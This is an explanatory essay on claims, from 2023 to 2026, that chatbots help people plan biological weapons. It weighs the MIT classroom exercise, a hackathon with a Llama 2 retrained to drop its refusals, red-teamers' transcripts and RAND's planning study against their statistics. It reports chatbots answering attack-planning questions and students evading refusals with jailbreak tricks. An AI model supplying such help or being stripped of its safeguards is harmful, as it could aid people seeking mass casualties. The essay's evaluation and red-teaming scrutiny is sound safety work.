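# AI and biological weapons: what headlines claimed and what the published evidence showed, 2023–2026

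## How a claim can be compared with its evidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text, including scientific papers, and answer questions in ordinary language. Since 2023, researchers, developers and legislators have argued over whether these models could help someone make a biological weapon, which uses a pathogen or toxin to harm people. Few people have both biological training and a desire to kill on a large scale. The worry is that a chatbot could make up for the missing training in people who have that desire.

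Early sceptics replied that a chatbot offers nothing that a search engine does not. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an overview of the debate from early 2026, quotes a response from Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness. He sees a stark difference between getting everything in one synthesised answer to a typed question and hunting for the pieces yourself, probably without success. Both positions are plausible, and only measurement can decide between them. Measurements exist, but the public mostly saw them as one-sentence claims, which usually left out the details of experimental design needed to judge whether they were fair.

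Most of these claims concern chatbots. Specialised programs that predict or design proteins raise separate questions, and a finding about one kind of system does not apply to the other.

### A trial in numbers

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the comparison resources, usually the internet alone. To measure it, researchers need a control group that does the same task without the model.

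In an invented trial, 40 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless laboratory exercise. The researchers randomly assign 20 of them to use a chatbot and the internet, and the other 20, the control group, to use the internet alone. Eight of the chatbot users (40 percent) and five of the control group (25 percent) succeed, so the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.6. A newspaper could report that the chatbot made amateurs 60 percent more successful, and the arithmetic would be right.

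Thirteen people succeeded in all, though. If the chatbot made no difference and the same thirteen would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still split them eight to five, or more unevenly, about half the time. That probability, 0.50, is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05, so the trial produced a null result, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference. This does not show that the chatbot is useless, because the data are consistent with both a drop of about 13 points in the success rate and a rise of about 40.

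Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a chatbot raised the true success rate from 25 to 40 percent, a trial with 20 people per group would find a significant difference only about 11 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent power, a common target, would take about 165 people per group. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the score differences in two early null results could have been significant with many more participants.

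Small trials can also mislead in the alarming direction, because those that do find uplift tend to exaggerate it. If five of the control group succeed, at least 13 of the 20 chatbot users must succeed before the p-value drops below 0.05. That is a gap of 40 percentage points, while the true gap in this example is 15.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for such trials, gives a similar warning. It estimates that a trial with 30 people per group has less than a 20 percent chance of detecting a moderate effect (0.4 of a standard deviation). That figure is consistent with the significance threshold of 0.005 that the paper recommends for new claims. At the customary threshold of 0.05, the chance would be about a third, which is still poor.

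*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes a dissenting view. Based on practice runs with volunteers, it argues that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" and recommends closely describing how participants use the model and react to errors. Such descriptions can explain why someone failed, which a success rate cannot, and may suggest safeguards. But they don't give a reliable estimate of the size of the uplift, which is what most public claims are about.

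### Three layers

A claim can diverge from its evidence at more than one stage. The data record who took part in a study, what they did and how they scored. The researchers then describe the data in an abstract, press release, blog post or system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety tests). Finally, other people describe the findings in news stories, speeches and policy papers.

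Research on health news suggests checking press releases for exaggeration before blaming journalists. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. Depending on the type of claim, 33 to 40 percent of the releases went further than the article. When a release exaggerated, 58 to 86 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 10 to 18 percent when it did not. The sample covers British health research from 2011, and the association does not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. It does show that the summary released with a study also needs checking against the study itself. Distortion can also be unintentional. *Misrepresentation of Randomized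 Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) defined "spin" as reporting that emphasises the benefit of a treatment, whether intentionally or not.

Authors' accounts of a study can be broader than its data, as two newsletters from RAND, an American policy research organisation, show. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) announced an interim report, and *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) announced the final one. In the final study, experts scored written plans. The earlier headline is about planning, but the later one is about the risk of attacks, a much broader question that scores for written plans cannot settle.

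In health research, the journal article normally exists by the time the press release goes out. With AI, the warning often comes first, and the test results may follow months later.

### Five questions and four verdicts

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a fill-in-the-blank sentence for reporting a trial. The blanks are for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. A claim that does not fit the sentence usually goes further than its evidence supports. Readers can check a headline in much the same way by asking five questions.

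1. Whom does the model help? A novice is a participant without the relevant training, but each study draws that line differently, and a result for novices says little about experts. Most of the biosecurity specialists whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.
2. Compared with what? "Uplift" usually means an improvement over the internet alone, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that OpenAI has used the word for the difference between one model version and another. The internet is also a moving baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, points out that search engines now build in AI and that control participants may consult a chatbot after hours. Either would make the measured uplift too small.
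3. At which task? Help with one step, or in one scenario, need not extend to the next.
4. With what outcome? A higher score, a faster finish and a completed experiment are different achievements.
5. Now or in the future? A sentence about what models may soon do is a forecast, and a trial of last year's model can neither confirm nor refute it. A precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out, belongs somewhere in between. It reports uncertainty about the present, though readers easily take it for a finding.

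Once these questions are answered, a claim can get one of four verdicts. A claim ran ahead if it went beyond what the data could support. Both alarming and reassuring claims can do this. In the invented trial, "chatbots turn amateurs into biologists" and "chatbots give amateurs no help" both run ahead. A claim matched if its scope and confidence fit the data, as in "chatbot users succeeded more often, but the trial was too small to exclude chance". A claim understated if the data supported a larger or firmer finding. If the invented trial had enrolled 200 people per group and found the same two success rates, the p-value would be about 0.002, and "no clear effect" would be an understatement.

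The last verdict is that outsiders cannot tell from the released material whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, an announcement might say that "participants did better with the model" without giving group sizes, scores or a description of the task. There can be good reasons to withhold details of a dangerous task, since they may themselves be dangerous, but publishing a group size or a margin of error is rarely a security risk. The claim may still be true, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

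Each layer should be judged separately, because a press release can misreport a careful paper. A claim should be judged against the evidence available when it was made. A forecast that later comes true counts in favour of the forecaster's judgement, but the data to support it were still missing at the time.

### Plans, quiz answers and laboratory work

The outcome deserves the most attention, because the studies measure three quite different things and headlines tend to merge them.

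Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models and sometimes people. Researchers can easily repeat them with each new model, but most test the model alone, so they don't show whether someone who wanted to cause harm would know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or be able to act on a right one.

Written plans come mainly from red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker and use a model to see what it would help them do. Specialists then grade the plans, so a feasibility grade is their opinion of a document. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) stated in RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, that their scoring covered only the planning phase and left out the laboratory work, which they expected to be harder.

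Work in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, draws on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Someone who knows every step of a procedure can still contaminate the sample or be unable to tell why an experiment failed. One of the main disputes in the field is how far a chatbot can replace this experience, and a study on paper cannot resolve it. But laboratory trials are slow and expensive, they use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, and developers have often replaced the model by the time the results appear. An attacker who succeeded in the lab would also still have to acquire materials, avoid detection and release the agent.

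Results that look contradictory may therefore be consistent. In the same year, a model can beat specialists on a quiz, slightly improve a written plan and make no measurable difference to laboratory work.

### Why past attacks are a poor check

Real biological attacks are too rare to use in place of these proxies. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years in the Global Terrorism Database. The attacks killed 0.25 people on average, and the median death toll was zero. Their report gives the share as 0.0001 percent, but the correct figure is about 0.017 percent, some 170 times higher. The report probably cut the fraction 0.00017 to 0.0001 and added a percent sign without converting it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* used 38 attacks from the same database for 1970 to 2019 and reported a share of 0.02 percent,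 which agrees with the corrected figure.

Thirty-six attacks in 50 years is fewer than one a year. At that rate, five years would bring three or four attacks, or about seven if AI doubled the rate. But even if the rate stayed the same and attacks occurred independently of one another, roughly 7 percent of five-year periods would have seven or more by chance, so a doubling could easily go unnoticed for years. The main fear is a single attack far worse than any in the record, and a list of mostly failed or minor attempts provides very little evidence about that risk.

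The record of biological attacks is also too thin to show what has held attackers back. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there is a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks, but so few biological cases that it is hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain very rare, so a lack of motive must explain a good part of that rarity. Walsh wrote in March 2024 that there were no reported cases of biological misuse involving AI. But biological attacks were so rare before chatbots that one would expect a year or two without a reported case whether or not the models help attackers.

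### The cases by date

The trials vary enormously in size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tabulates human studies that range from eight participants in a laboratory to the 527 red teams of its own trial. The main studies and warnings on biology are these:

- June 2023: a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots.
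- July 2023: testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic.
- October 2023: a follow-up to the MIT exercise, with a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed.
- October 2023: RAND's interim report on planning exercises.
- January 2024: RAND's final report, with 15 teams.
- January 2024: OpenAI's early-warning study, a set of written tasks for 50 biologists and 50 students.
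- 2024: Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts.
- 2025: Anthropic's laboratory trial with eight participants.
- April 2025: the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on laboratory troubleshooting.
- May 2025: Anthropic's precautionary classification of Claude Opus 4, with a controlled trial.
- July 2025: OpenAI's precautionary classification of ChatGPT agent.
- December 2025: *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small trial with novices.
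- February 2026: a laboratory trial with 153 novices by the non-profit Active Site.
- 2026: an on-screen trial with 57 novices.

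## Demonstrations without a comparison group: the 2023 MIT classroom exercise and its successors

Much of the public debate about chatbots and pandemics goes back to a one-hour exercise in an MIT classroom. In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* what chatbots told people without scientific training who asked for help causing a pandemic. "Dual-use" technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The senior author, Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who had warned about engineered pandemics for years, was involved in most of the demonstrations described below.

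### One hour in a classroom

In the course, called Safeguarding the Future, students and instructors without graduate-level training in the sciences formed three groups of three or four. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. They had 60 minutes to get the chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. Afterwards each group reported what it had found, and the paper is based on those reports.

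Within the hour, the groups obtained only text: the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, references to published laboratory methods, and advice about equipment, suppliers and outside firms that might do the work for them.

Only in the methods section at the end does the paper describe the study as a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". There the researchers also acknowledge that they neither repeated the prompts nor kept detailed records. (Researchers pre-register an experiment by publishing the plan before they run it, which stops them from picking out the most striking result afterwards.) The only replication was that the three groups worked independently.

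The exercise also had no control group, and two of its features make that more serious. The students could use search engines on their own devices, so the paper does not show which discoveries they owed to a chatbot. And although they had no technical background in the life sciences, they had already heard experts discuss biological risks, they knew what a deliberate pandemic was, and the course had probably given them some idea of what to ask. The natural comparison group would have been classmates with the same preparation and only a search engine, but with a dozen people at most, even that would have produced a very rough answer.

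The exercise was much better suited to testing the chatbots' safeguards. One example is enough to show that a model will answer a dangerous question, so no control group is needed. The chatbots gave most of their answers without resistance. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them with tricks that were easy to find online, while the third met none. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning with human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to steer a model towards acceptable answers, had failed to keep harmful information from the students. The evidence supported that conclusion for the models of early 2023.

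### A forecast with a condition attached

In the abstract, Soice and colleagues went well beyond safeguards. They wrote that, judging by their results, language models would put pandemic pathogens within reach of a great many people, including some who had barely worked in a laboratory, "as soon as they are credibly identified". Several pages later, they wrote that chatbots "cannot yet" reliably show non-experts how to start a pandemic, let alone within an hour.

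The two statements are compatible only because the paper attributes the chatbots' failure mostly to gaps in public knowledge about pathogens and only secondarily to the chatbots. Of the four pathogens, one would certainly start a pandemic if released, but it is far too difficult for non-scientists to make. The other three are more accessible, but existing immunity or doubtful transmissibility makes a pandemic unlikely. According to the paper, the chatbots therefore gave much the same answers as an expert would. No publicly known pathogen was both obtainable and likely to spread, and "as soon as they are credibly identified" refers to pathogens of that kind.

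The forecast is that scientists will identify such a pathogen and that chatbots will then put it within reach of untrained people. The exercise provided no evidence about the first prediction and little for the second. The students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a laboratory procedure. The authors thought there was little need, because the published instructions were already so detailed. This reasoning assumes that untrained people could follow the instructions without tacit knowledge. It also weakens the case that chatbots matter, since anyone could have followed the same instructions before chatbots existed.

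The students themselves recognized that the laboratory work was beyond them, so one group asked how someone without the skills might get it done. Nobody tested whether a firm would accept an order for that work. The chatbots also overlooked a requirement for one of the four pathogens. The authors caught the omission, but a novice working alone might well have missed it.

The abstract went beyond what the exercise measured. It also left out the admission that chatbots could not yet do the job, and many readers of a scientific paper read only the abstract. The discussion section's claim that bright students without relevant training can have chatbots walk them through "identifying and acquiring" known pathogens is harder to defend, because the students had identified some pathogens but only read about how to acquire them.

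The first part of the forecast looks less remote now than it did in 2023. In August 2026, after researchers reported viruses created with AI, Esvelt told the Boston public broadcaster GBH that it was hard to see how science would not learn to make viruses that escape existing immunity, because the same knowledge is needed to design vaccines that natural viruses cannot evolve around (*Human viruses created by AI*, 2026). He was still describing a future capability. In a report on the same work carried by the Florida public radio station WLRN (2026), Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called it a big breakthrough and said that there was no real governance to prevent misuse. The work makes it more likely that someone will identify a dangerous pathogen, but because specialists did it, it provides no evidence that a chatbot could help a novice to make one.

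### From the paper to the headlines

In the British health research described earlier, exaggeration often began in the press release, but here it began in the paper's abstract. A journalist could therefore quote the paper accurately and still mislead readers. Some outlets also added their own errors.

The technology site The Decoder headlined its story *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, followed by the words "study finds". The closest passage in the paper is a summary sentence, which states that AI "threatens to allow" people without laboratory training to identify, acquire and release viruses. The headline dropped "threatens to" and so presented a warning about the future as a finding about the present. It also introduced the verb "create", although no participant created anything. The article described a classroom exercise and listed the chatbots, but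 it omitted the "cannot yet" sentence and the paper's description of its methods. It also called the exercise a field study by "Cambridge and Harvard Universities". One author was at Harvard, but the University of Cambridge was not involved. The mistake probably came from MIT's address in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The word "new" was wrong in the headline of Business Insider India's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023). All four pathogens came from the existing scientific literature, and the article itself named one, a virus familiar to almost everyone. A reader of the headline alone would think that students had invented diseases. The article also stated that the chatbots had suggested viruses that would do widespread damage because of low immunity and high transmissibility. According to the paper, this was true of only one. The chatbots had described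 the other three as much less certain threats, because people already had some immunity or because the virus did not spread well enough. The article did report that chatbots could not yet help someone without expertise carry out an attack.

Business Insider India had taken the story from Axios' *Another AI threat*, which added two claims. It called the participants undergraduates, though the paper refers only to "non-scientist students", and the groups also included instructors. More consequentially, it said the chatbots had "provided information not commonly known among experts". The paper contains no such claim. It reports that the chatbots recommended the same methods an expert would, which is close to the opposite. Axios had interviewed Esvelt and may have got the claim from him, but it gave no source. If true, this would have been the most important result of the exercise, since it would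 mean that chatbots can help specialists too.

Axios also noted, as the abstract did not, that identifying or designing a virus on a screen is different from engineering it in a laboratory and then successfully releasing it. Readers needed this caveat most, but it appeared well below an opening that stated as fact that genetic engineering and AI had already "dramatically reduced" the skills, money and time needed for a catastrophe.

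MIT News, which collects press coverage of MIT researchers, then summarised the Axios story and repeated both additions, the undergraduate class and the information "not commonly known among experts". Anyone who checked these claims on MIT's website would have found them apparently confirmed by the institution where the exercise took place.

*Science* also covered the exercise, in a news story by Robert F. Service. MIT News quotes the story as reporting Esvelt's alarm that AI could help someone with no science background and evil intentions to "design and order a virus capable of unleashing a pandemic". "Could" is a fair hedge, but the quotation omits the condition stated in the abstract. The students had looked up viruses rather than designed them, and according to the paper, the only one of the four that was certain to cause a pandemic was out of reach for non-scientists. MIT News's summary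 of a story in the online magazine Vox sounds milder. It says Esvelt and his students found that language models "could make it easier" to create such pathogens. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether chatbots made this easier.

Some critics were too dismissive of the exercise. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it a "thought experiment", although real people had questioned real chatbots. They also argued that much, if not all, of such information is available to anyone with above-average search skills. They may be right, but testing that claim would also require a control group, which the exercise lacked.

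The most careful account from 2023 came from the research policy news service Science|Business. It quoted the forecast from the abstract and said in the next sentence that a chatbot could not yet take anyone through the creation of a pandemic. It explained that the chatbots had missed key steps and that existing immunity made some of the pathogens doubtful threats. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists told the outlet that turning AI-generated designs into reality requires laboratory know-how that an average person lacks and that takes several years to acquire. Oliver Crook, who develops protein design software at Oxford, was less worried about high school students than about scientists with doctorates who could move into unfamiliar fields, a group the exercise had excluded.

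Even this article omitted a qualification. It said the paper had concluded that AI companies could eliminate nearly all of the risk by removing a small part of the virology literature from their training data. The paper based this on a "preliminary assessment", which covered under 1 percent of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. By then, two US senators had cited the exercise in a request for an official investigation.

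### A model without its safeguards

In October 2023 Esvelt and a partly different team published a larger demonstration, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They studied models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot take them back, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it, including to stop it from refusing requests.

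The team recruited 17 people in the Boston area, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. None did research in virology. Each had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a historical pandemic. They put their questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model side by side, one with Meta's safeguards and one retrained to remove them. The retraining cost about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the original model. Participants could also search the web.

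Unusually, the organisers told participants to make their feigned malicious intent obvious. They wanted to simulate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards, and reasoned that even 2023's imperfect safeguards should catch a request from a self-declared terrorist. Eleven of the 17 followed this instruction closely. The safeguarded version almost always refused them, and the altered version almost always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful.

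To assess the conversations, the team privately mapped several routes to the virus and made a checklist of the key information for each. No participant obtained enough for any route, although one came very close. According to the abstract, the altered model gave "some participants" nearly all the key information, which is a slightly stronger claim.

When participants had missed something, the team asked the altered model the right question and got the information every time. The team estimated that the model could guide a user along the easiest route in half an hour, provided that the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, an ability that largely separates experts from novices. The participants had wasted considerable time on invented references and false statements, and one may have failed only because the model gave poor information at a critical point.

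The hackathon compared a model with safardguards to the same model without them. This is the right design for finding out what safeguards do and how easily they can be removed, and it produced good evidence on both. It could not measure uplift, because no team worked with only the internet. RAND's planning exercises, under way at the time, did include such teams.

Critics objected almost at once that the exercise had no search-engine control group. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, writing that they were not claiming that models provide information that is "otherwise unattainable". They argued that models save people from reading dozens of pages, simplify the content and let them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that people act differently when something looks easy. The argument is reasonable, but it is about speed and ease, which a control group could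 have measured.

One of the authors went further in an online reply, speaking personally. The author agreed that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The author also accepted that the study did not show that the open models of the day significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The team was considering whether to add a control group afterwards. Participants in that group might have done better because they had read the published paper, but that would have made the chatbot look less useful, so it could not have produced a false alarm.

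No participant obtained all the necessary information with the chatbots, so a control group without them could not have done worse by that measure. Any uplift would have had to appear in partial results, such as the number of checklist items each person found. Splitting the 17 participants into two groups would also have left eight or nine people in each, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

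In the author's view, the remaining argument was about the future: later models would make fewer mistakes, and a chatbot's real value lies in tutoring. Beginners in a laboratory rarely need to ask how to hold a pipette, but they often need to ask which method will show whether an experiment has worked. They usually ask a senior graduate student, but a chatbot could answer instead. Sceptics in the same discussion replied that these questions are innocent and that any model will answer them, with or without safeguards, so restricting open models alone achieves little. They also doubted that a lack of explanations was the main obstacle, as opposed to equipment, materials and the ability to follow complicated instructions accurately.

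Both sides had a point, and the hackathon could not settle the dispute. The paper says that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good, and then adds, "Future models will." That forecast rests on a general trend in AI and would have been about as plausible without the 17 participants. The author who replied to critics granted that the team might have been able to make the same case without an experiment, but thought policymakers would have found the point less clear. On that account, the hackathon was partly an illustration for people who would not have been persuaded by an argument alone.

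### A box of test tubes

The most vivid illustration came before either paper was published. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to brief officials on AI and biological weapons. According to the programme note for Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, he carried a small black box into a secure building next to the White House in April 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic "if assembled correctly", and that a chatbot had given Casagrande the recipe.

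Dance assigned the roles differently in a later account, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (New York Times, April 2026). According to Dance, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a deadly pathogen, received accurate instructions and a list of materials, and put the unassembled pieces into the tubes, which a colleague then took to the meeting. The two accounts could both be true, since Casagrande could have received the recipe through Esvelt. But who typed the questions matters for judging uplift, because Esvelt is an expert in genetic engineering who knew what to ask, could tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and could have found the materials without a chatbot.

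The tubes proved that someone could buy the ingredients. That is worrying, but it concerns the companies that sell them and would be equally true if Esvelt had used a textbook. The phrase "if assembled correctly" assumes that all the laboratory work succeeds. For safety reasons, neither the conversation with ChatGPT nor a description of the materials is public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the chatbot contributed.

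Bloomberg called the demonstration a "stunt" in its programme note and reported that it had alarmed White House officials. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a 2026 essay on an effective altruism forum, retells it and then turns to the New York Times report of April 2026, noting that the briefing had taken place three years earlier. Both stories rest on experts questioning chatbots, and neither included a measurement that could show whether the help had grown, although placing them side by side makes them look like a trend.

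Other groups have since given similar demonstrations. Hansen, of the non-profit CivAI, showed the news service States Newsroom how someone might misuse a current model, in a demonstration that is unavailable to the public. A reporter can truthfully write that it looked alarming, but readers have no way to assess whether the alarm was justified.

### Conversations in the New York Times

Dance also had more than a dozen conversations with chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which scientists had given the newspaper. Topics included how to obtain genetic material, spread a pathogen and avoid detection. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the report in full as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), with the companies' replies and the doubts of outside experts.

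David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, gave the strongest testimony. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before release, and he said that it explained how to make a known pathogen resistant to treatment and then outlined an attack, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If a specialist with his experience learned something from the chatbot, it had contributed at least some ideas. His judgement deserves weight, but readers cannot check it, because a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the product and the newspaper withheld the specifics.

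The newspaper also showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who used to work at a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, since turning a virus into a weapon can be harder for them than making it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a fine Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together, but he too was concerned about experienced people. On this evidence, the transcripts are more worrying for the help they might give experts than novices, whereas the two MIT papers were mainly about people without training.

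The companies disputed that the conversations contained enough detail to cause harm. Google's experts considered the answers given to Esvelt harmless and publicly available, and a spokesperson said that its newest models no longer answered the more serious questions. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what someone would need in order to act. That distinction is sound, although developers have an interest in drawing it. An anonymous scientist had received 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He acknowledged that they were not entirely accurate but thought they could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. That depends on which parts were wrong and whether the reader would have noticed the errors.

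The conversations may not have been typical, because the scientists chose which ones to share and some of them wanted to draw attention to a danger. A dozen alarming answers could come from twenty attempts or from several thousand. A refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts would give a better picture. The article mentions a report of this kind, in which Google's latest model did worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions.

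Its original headline was fairly precise about the audience, because the bots had told scientists. When the news site Newser summarised the report in *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026), it added the line "Chatbots Are Quietly Teaching How to Build Bioweapons". That line omits the scientists and the fact that they were testing the systems, and "teaching" implies that somebody learned how to build a bioweapon.

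The report includes one case that was not a test. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator said that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. If the allegation is true, at least one would-be attacker has consulted a chatbot, whereas Walsh observed in March 2024 that there were no reported cases. This would not show that the chatbot helped. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, the man had looked for information already available online. He was also a trained doctor, so the case provides little evidence about novices.

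A transcript proves that a model gave a particular answer to a particular person, which is useful and embarrassing to know if the company promised that its model would refuse. It does not prove that the answer is correct, that the person could not have found it in an afternoon of searching, or that the person could have used it. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a similar view of the developers' far more systematic tests. These tests arguably fail to measure the physical obstacles that sceptics emphasise, so Epoch AI thought that answering the sceptics would probably require studies of people doing physical work.

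### The case for publishing early

Soice, Esvelt and their colleagues had reasons not to wait for studies with a comparison group. They judged their results concerning enough to publish so that others could address the vulnerability. They wanted outside experts to test models before release, developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and companies that make synthetic DNA to screen every order. These proposals do not depend on a precise estimate of uplift. Esvelt had a professional stake in the last one because he is affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on such screening.

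The classroom paper treated the risk of revealing the vulnerability as tolerable because the accessible pathogens were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released one. Yet it also calculated that releasing one would kill a million people in expectation, even if the pathogen had only a 5 percent chance of starting a pandemic. The case for publication must therefore have also depended on the assumption that hardly anyone would try. Gopal and colleagues made this assumption explicit for the virus they chose, arguing that terrorists were unlikely to commit significant resources to something with a roughly 95 percent chance of failing to spread. They also withheld the detailed conversations. These are sensible reasons to publish, but they also call for a calmer abstract, since a pathogen too unpromising to tempt a terrorist is weak evidence that chatbots are about to make pandemics widely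 accessible.

Three years later Esvelt defended the practice, telling the New York Times, "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." He and other scientists worried that news articles might serve as a road map for attackers, but they hoped that public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer. The Star's reprint contains some support for this hope. Relman said that the company he worked for had added safeguards after his tests, although he found them insufficient, and Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse questions about a particular threat to agriculture. A company could make such changes after a private warning too, so the benefit of going public depends on how often companies ignore private warnings, and there is hardly any published evidence on that.

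## Planning exercises: RAND's interim and final reports

Unlike the MIT classroom exercise and the hackathon, RAND's planning exercise included teams that had the internet but no chatbot. The interim report by Mouton and colleagues, published in October 2023, described worrying answers from chatbots but did not determine their practical effect. Their final report, published in January 2024, gave scores for the teams' plans and found no significant difference between teams with a chatbot and teams without one. In those three months, the public account of the project went from alarm to reassurance.

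### An interim report two weeks before a summit

RAND's interim report, published on 16 October 2023, explained the method and gave examples of the models' output, including a discussion of how an attacker might obtain and spread a pathogen. RAND announced the report cautiously, in line with the evidence. In its newsletter, it wrote that language models could produce "concerning outputs that could assist in planning a biological attack", and in the next sentence that it remained to be seen whether this went beyond the harmful information already online. The summary on RAND's website, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces in part, also left the operational impact to future research.

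Journalists preferred another sentence from the website summary. Mouton and colleagues wrote that biological attacks that had failed for lack of information might succeed in a world where AI tools have all the information needed. The online magazine Impakter quoted this, as did Fast Company Middle East, which added that filling the gaps in attackers' knowledge "could be all the help they need". The forecast depends on AI tools supplying the missing information, which RAND had set up the exercise to test.

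The cybersecurity news site Dark Reading made the strongest claims. Its article *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* (2023) said that jailbroken chatbots, which users have tricked into ignoring their safeguards, could give "in-depth, accurate instructions" for biological attacks, and that RAND's experts had queried an "uncensored" model. Fast Company Middle East had read the same RAND report as acknowledging that AI alone was unlikely to provide step-by-step instructions. RAND's final report later showed that both models tested had kept their safeguards, that one refused many detailed questions, and that some answers were wrong.

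The interim report's timing gave it more weight than its contents did. The British news site TechRound noted that bioweapons were on the agenda of the UK's AI safety summit the following month, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned in July that AI systems could help create such weapons within two to three years. The summit opened on 1 November, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. RAND had not yet published any comparison between teams, so the report did not test Amodei's forecast, though a reader could easily think it did.

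Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected on 2 November that a model might save a little time over a search engine, but an attacker would still have to do the hard laboratory work. DailyAI, which quoted him, reported in January that RAND's final report had "confirmed" his assessment. The report could not have confirmed it, because the teams never entered a laboratory.

### Fifteen teams and eight judges

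For the main comparison, RAND formed 12 three-person teams, which it called red cells. It suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biological experience and someone used to working with language models. The participants were therefore not novices, though some knew little about past biological attacks. Including three extra teams, 45 researchers took part, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which also helped design the study.

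The teams worked on four scenarios, each specifying an attacker, a goal, a location and the available resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a model RAND called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the 12 teams at random and did not name the models.

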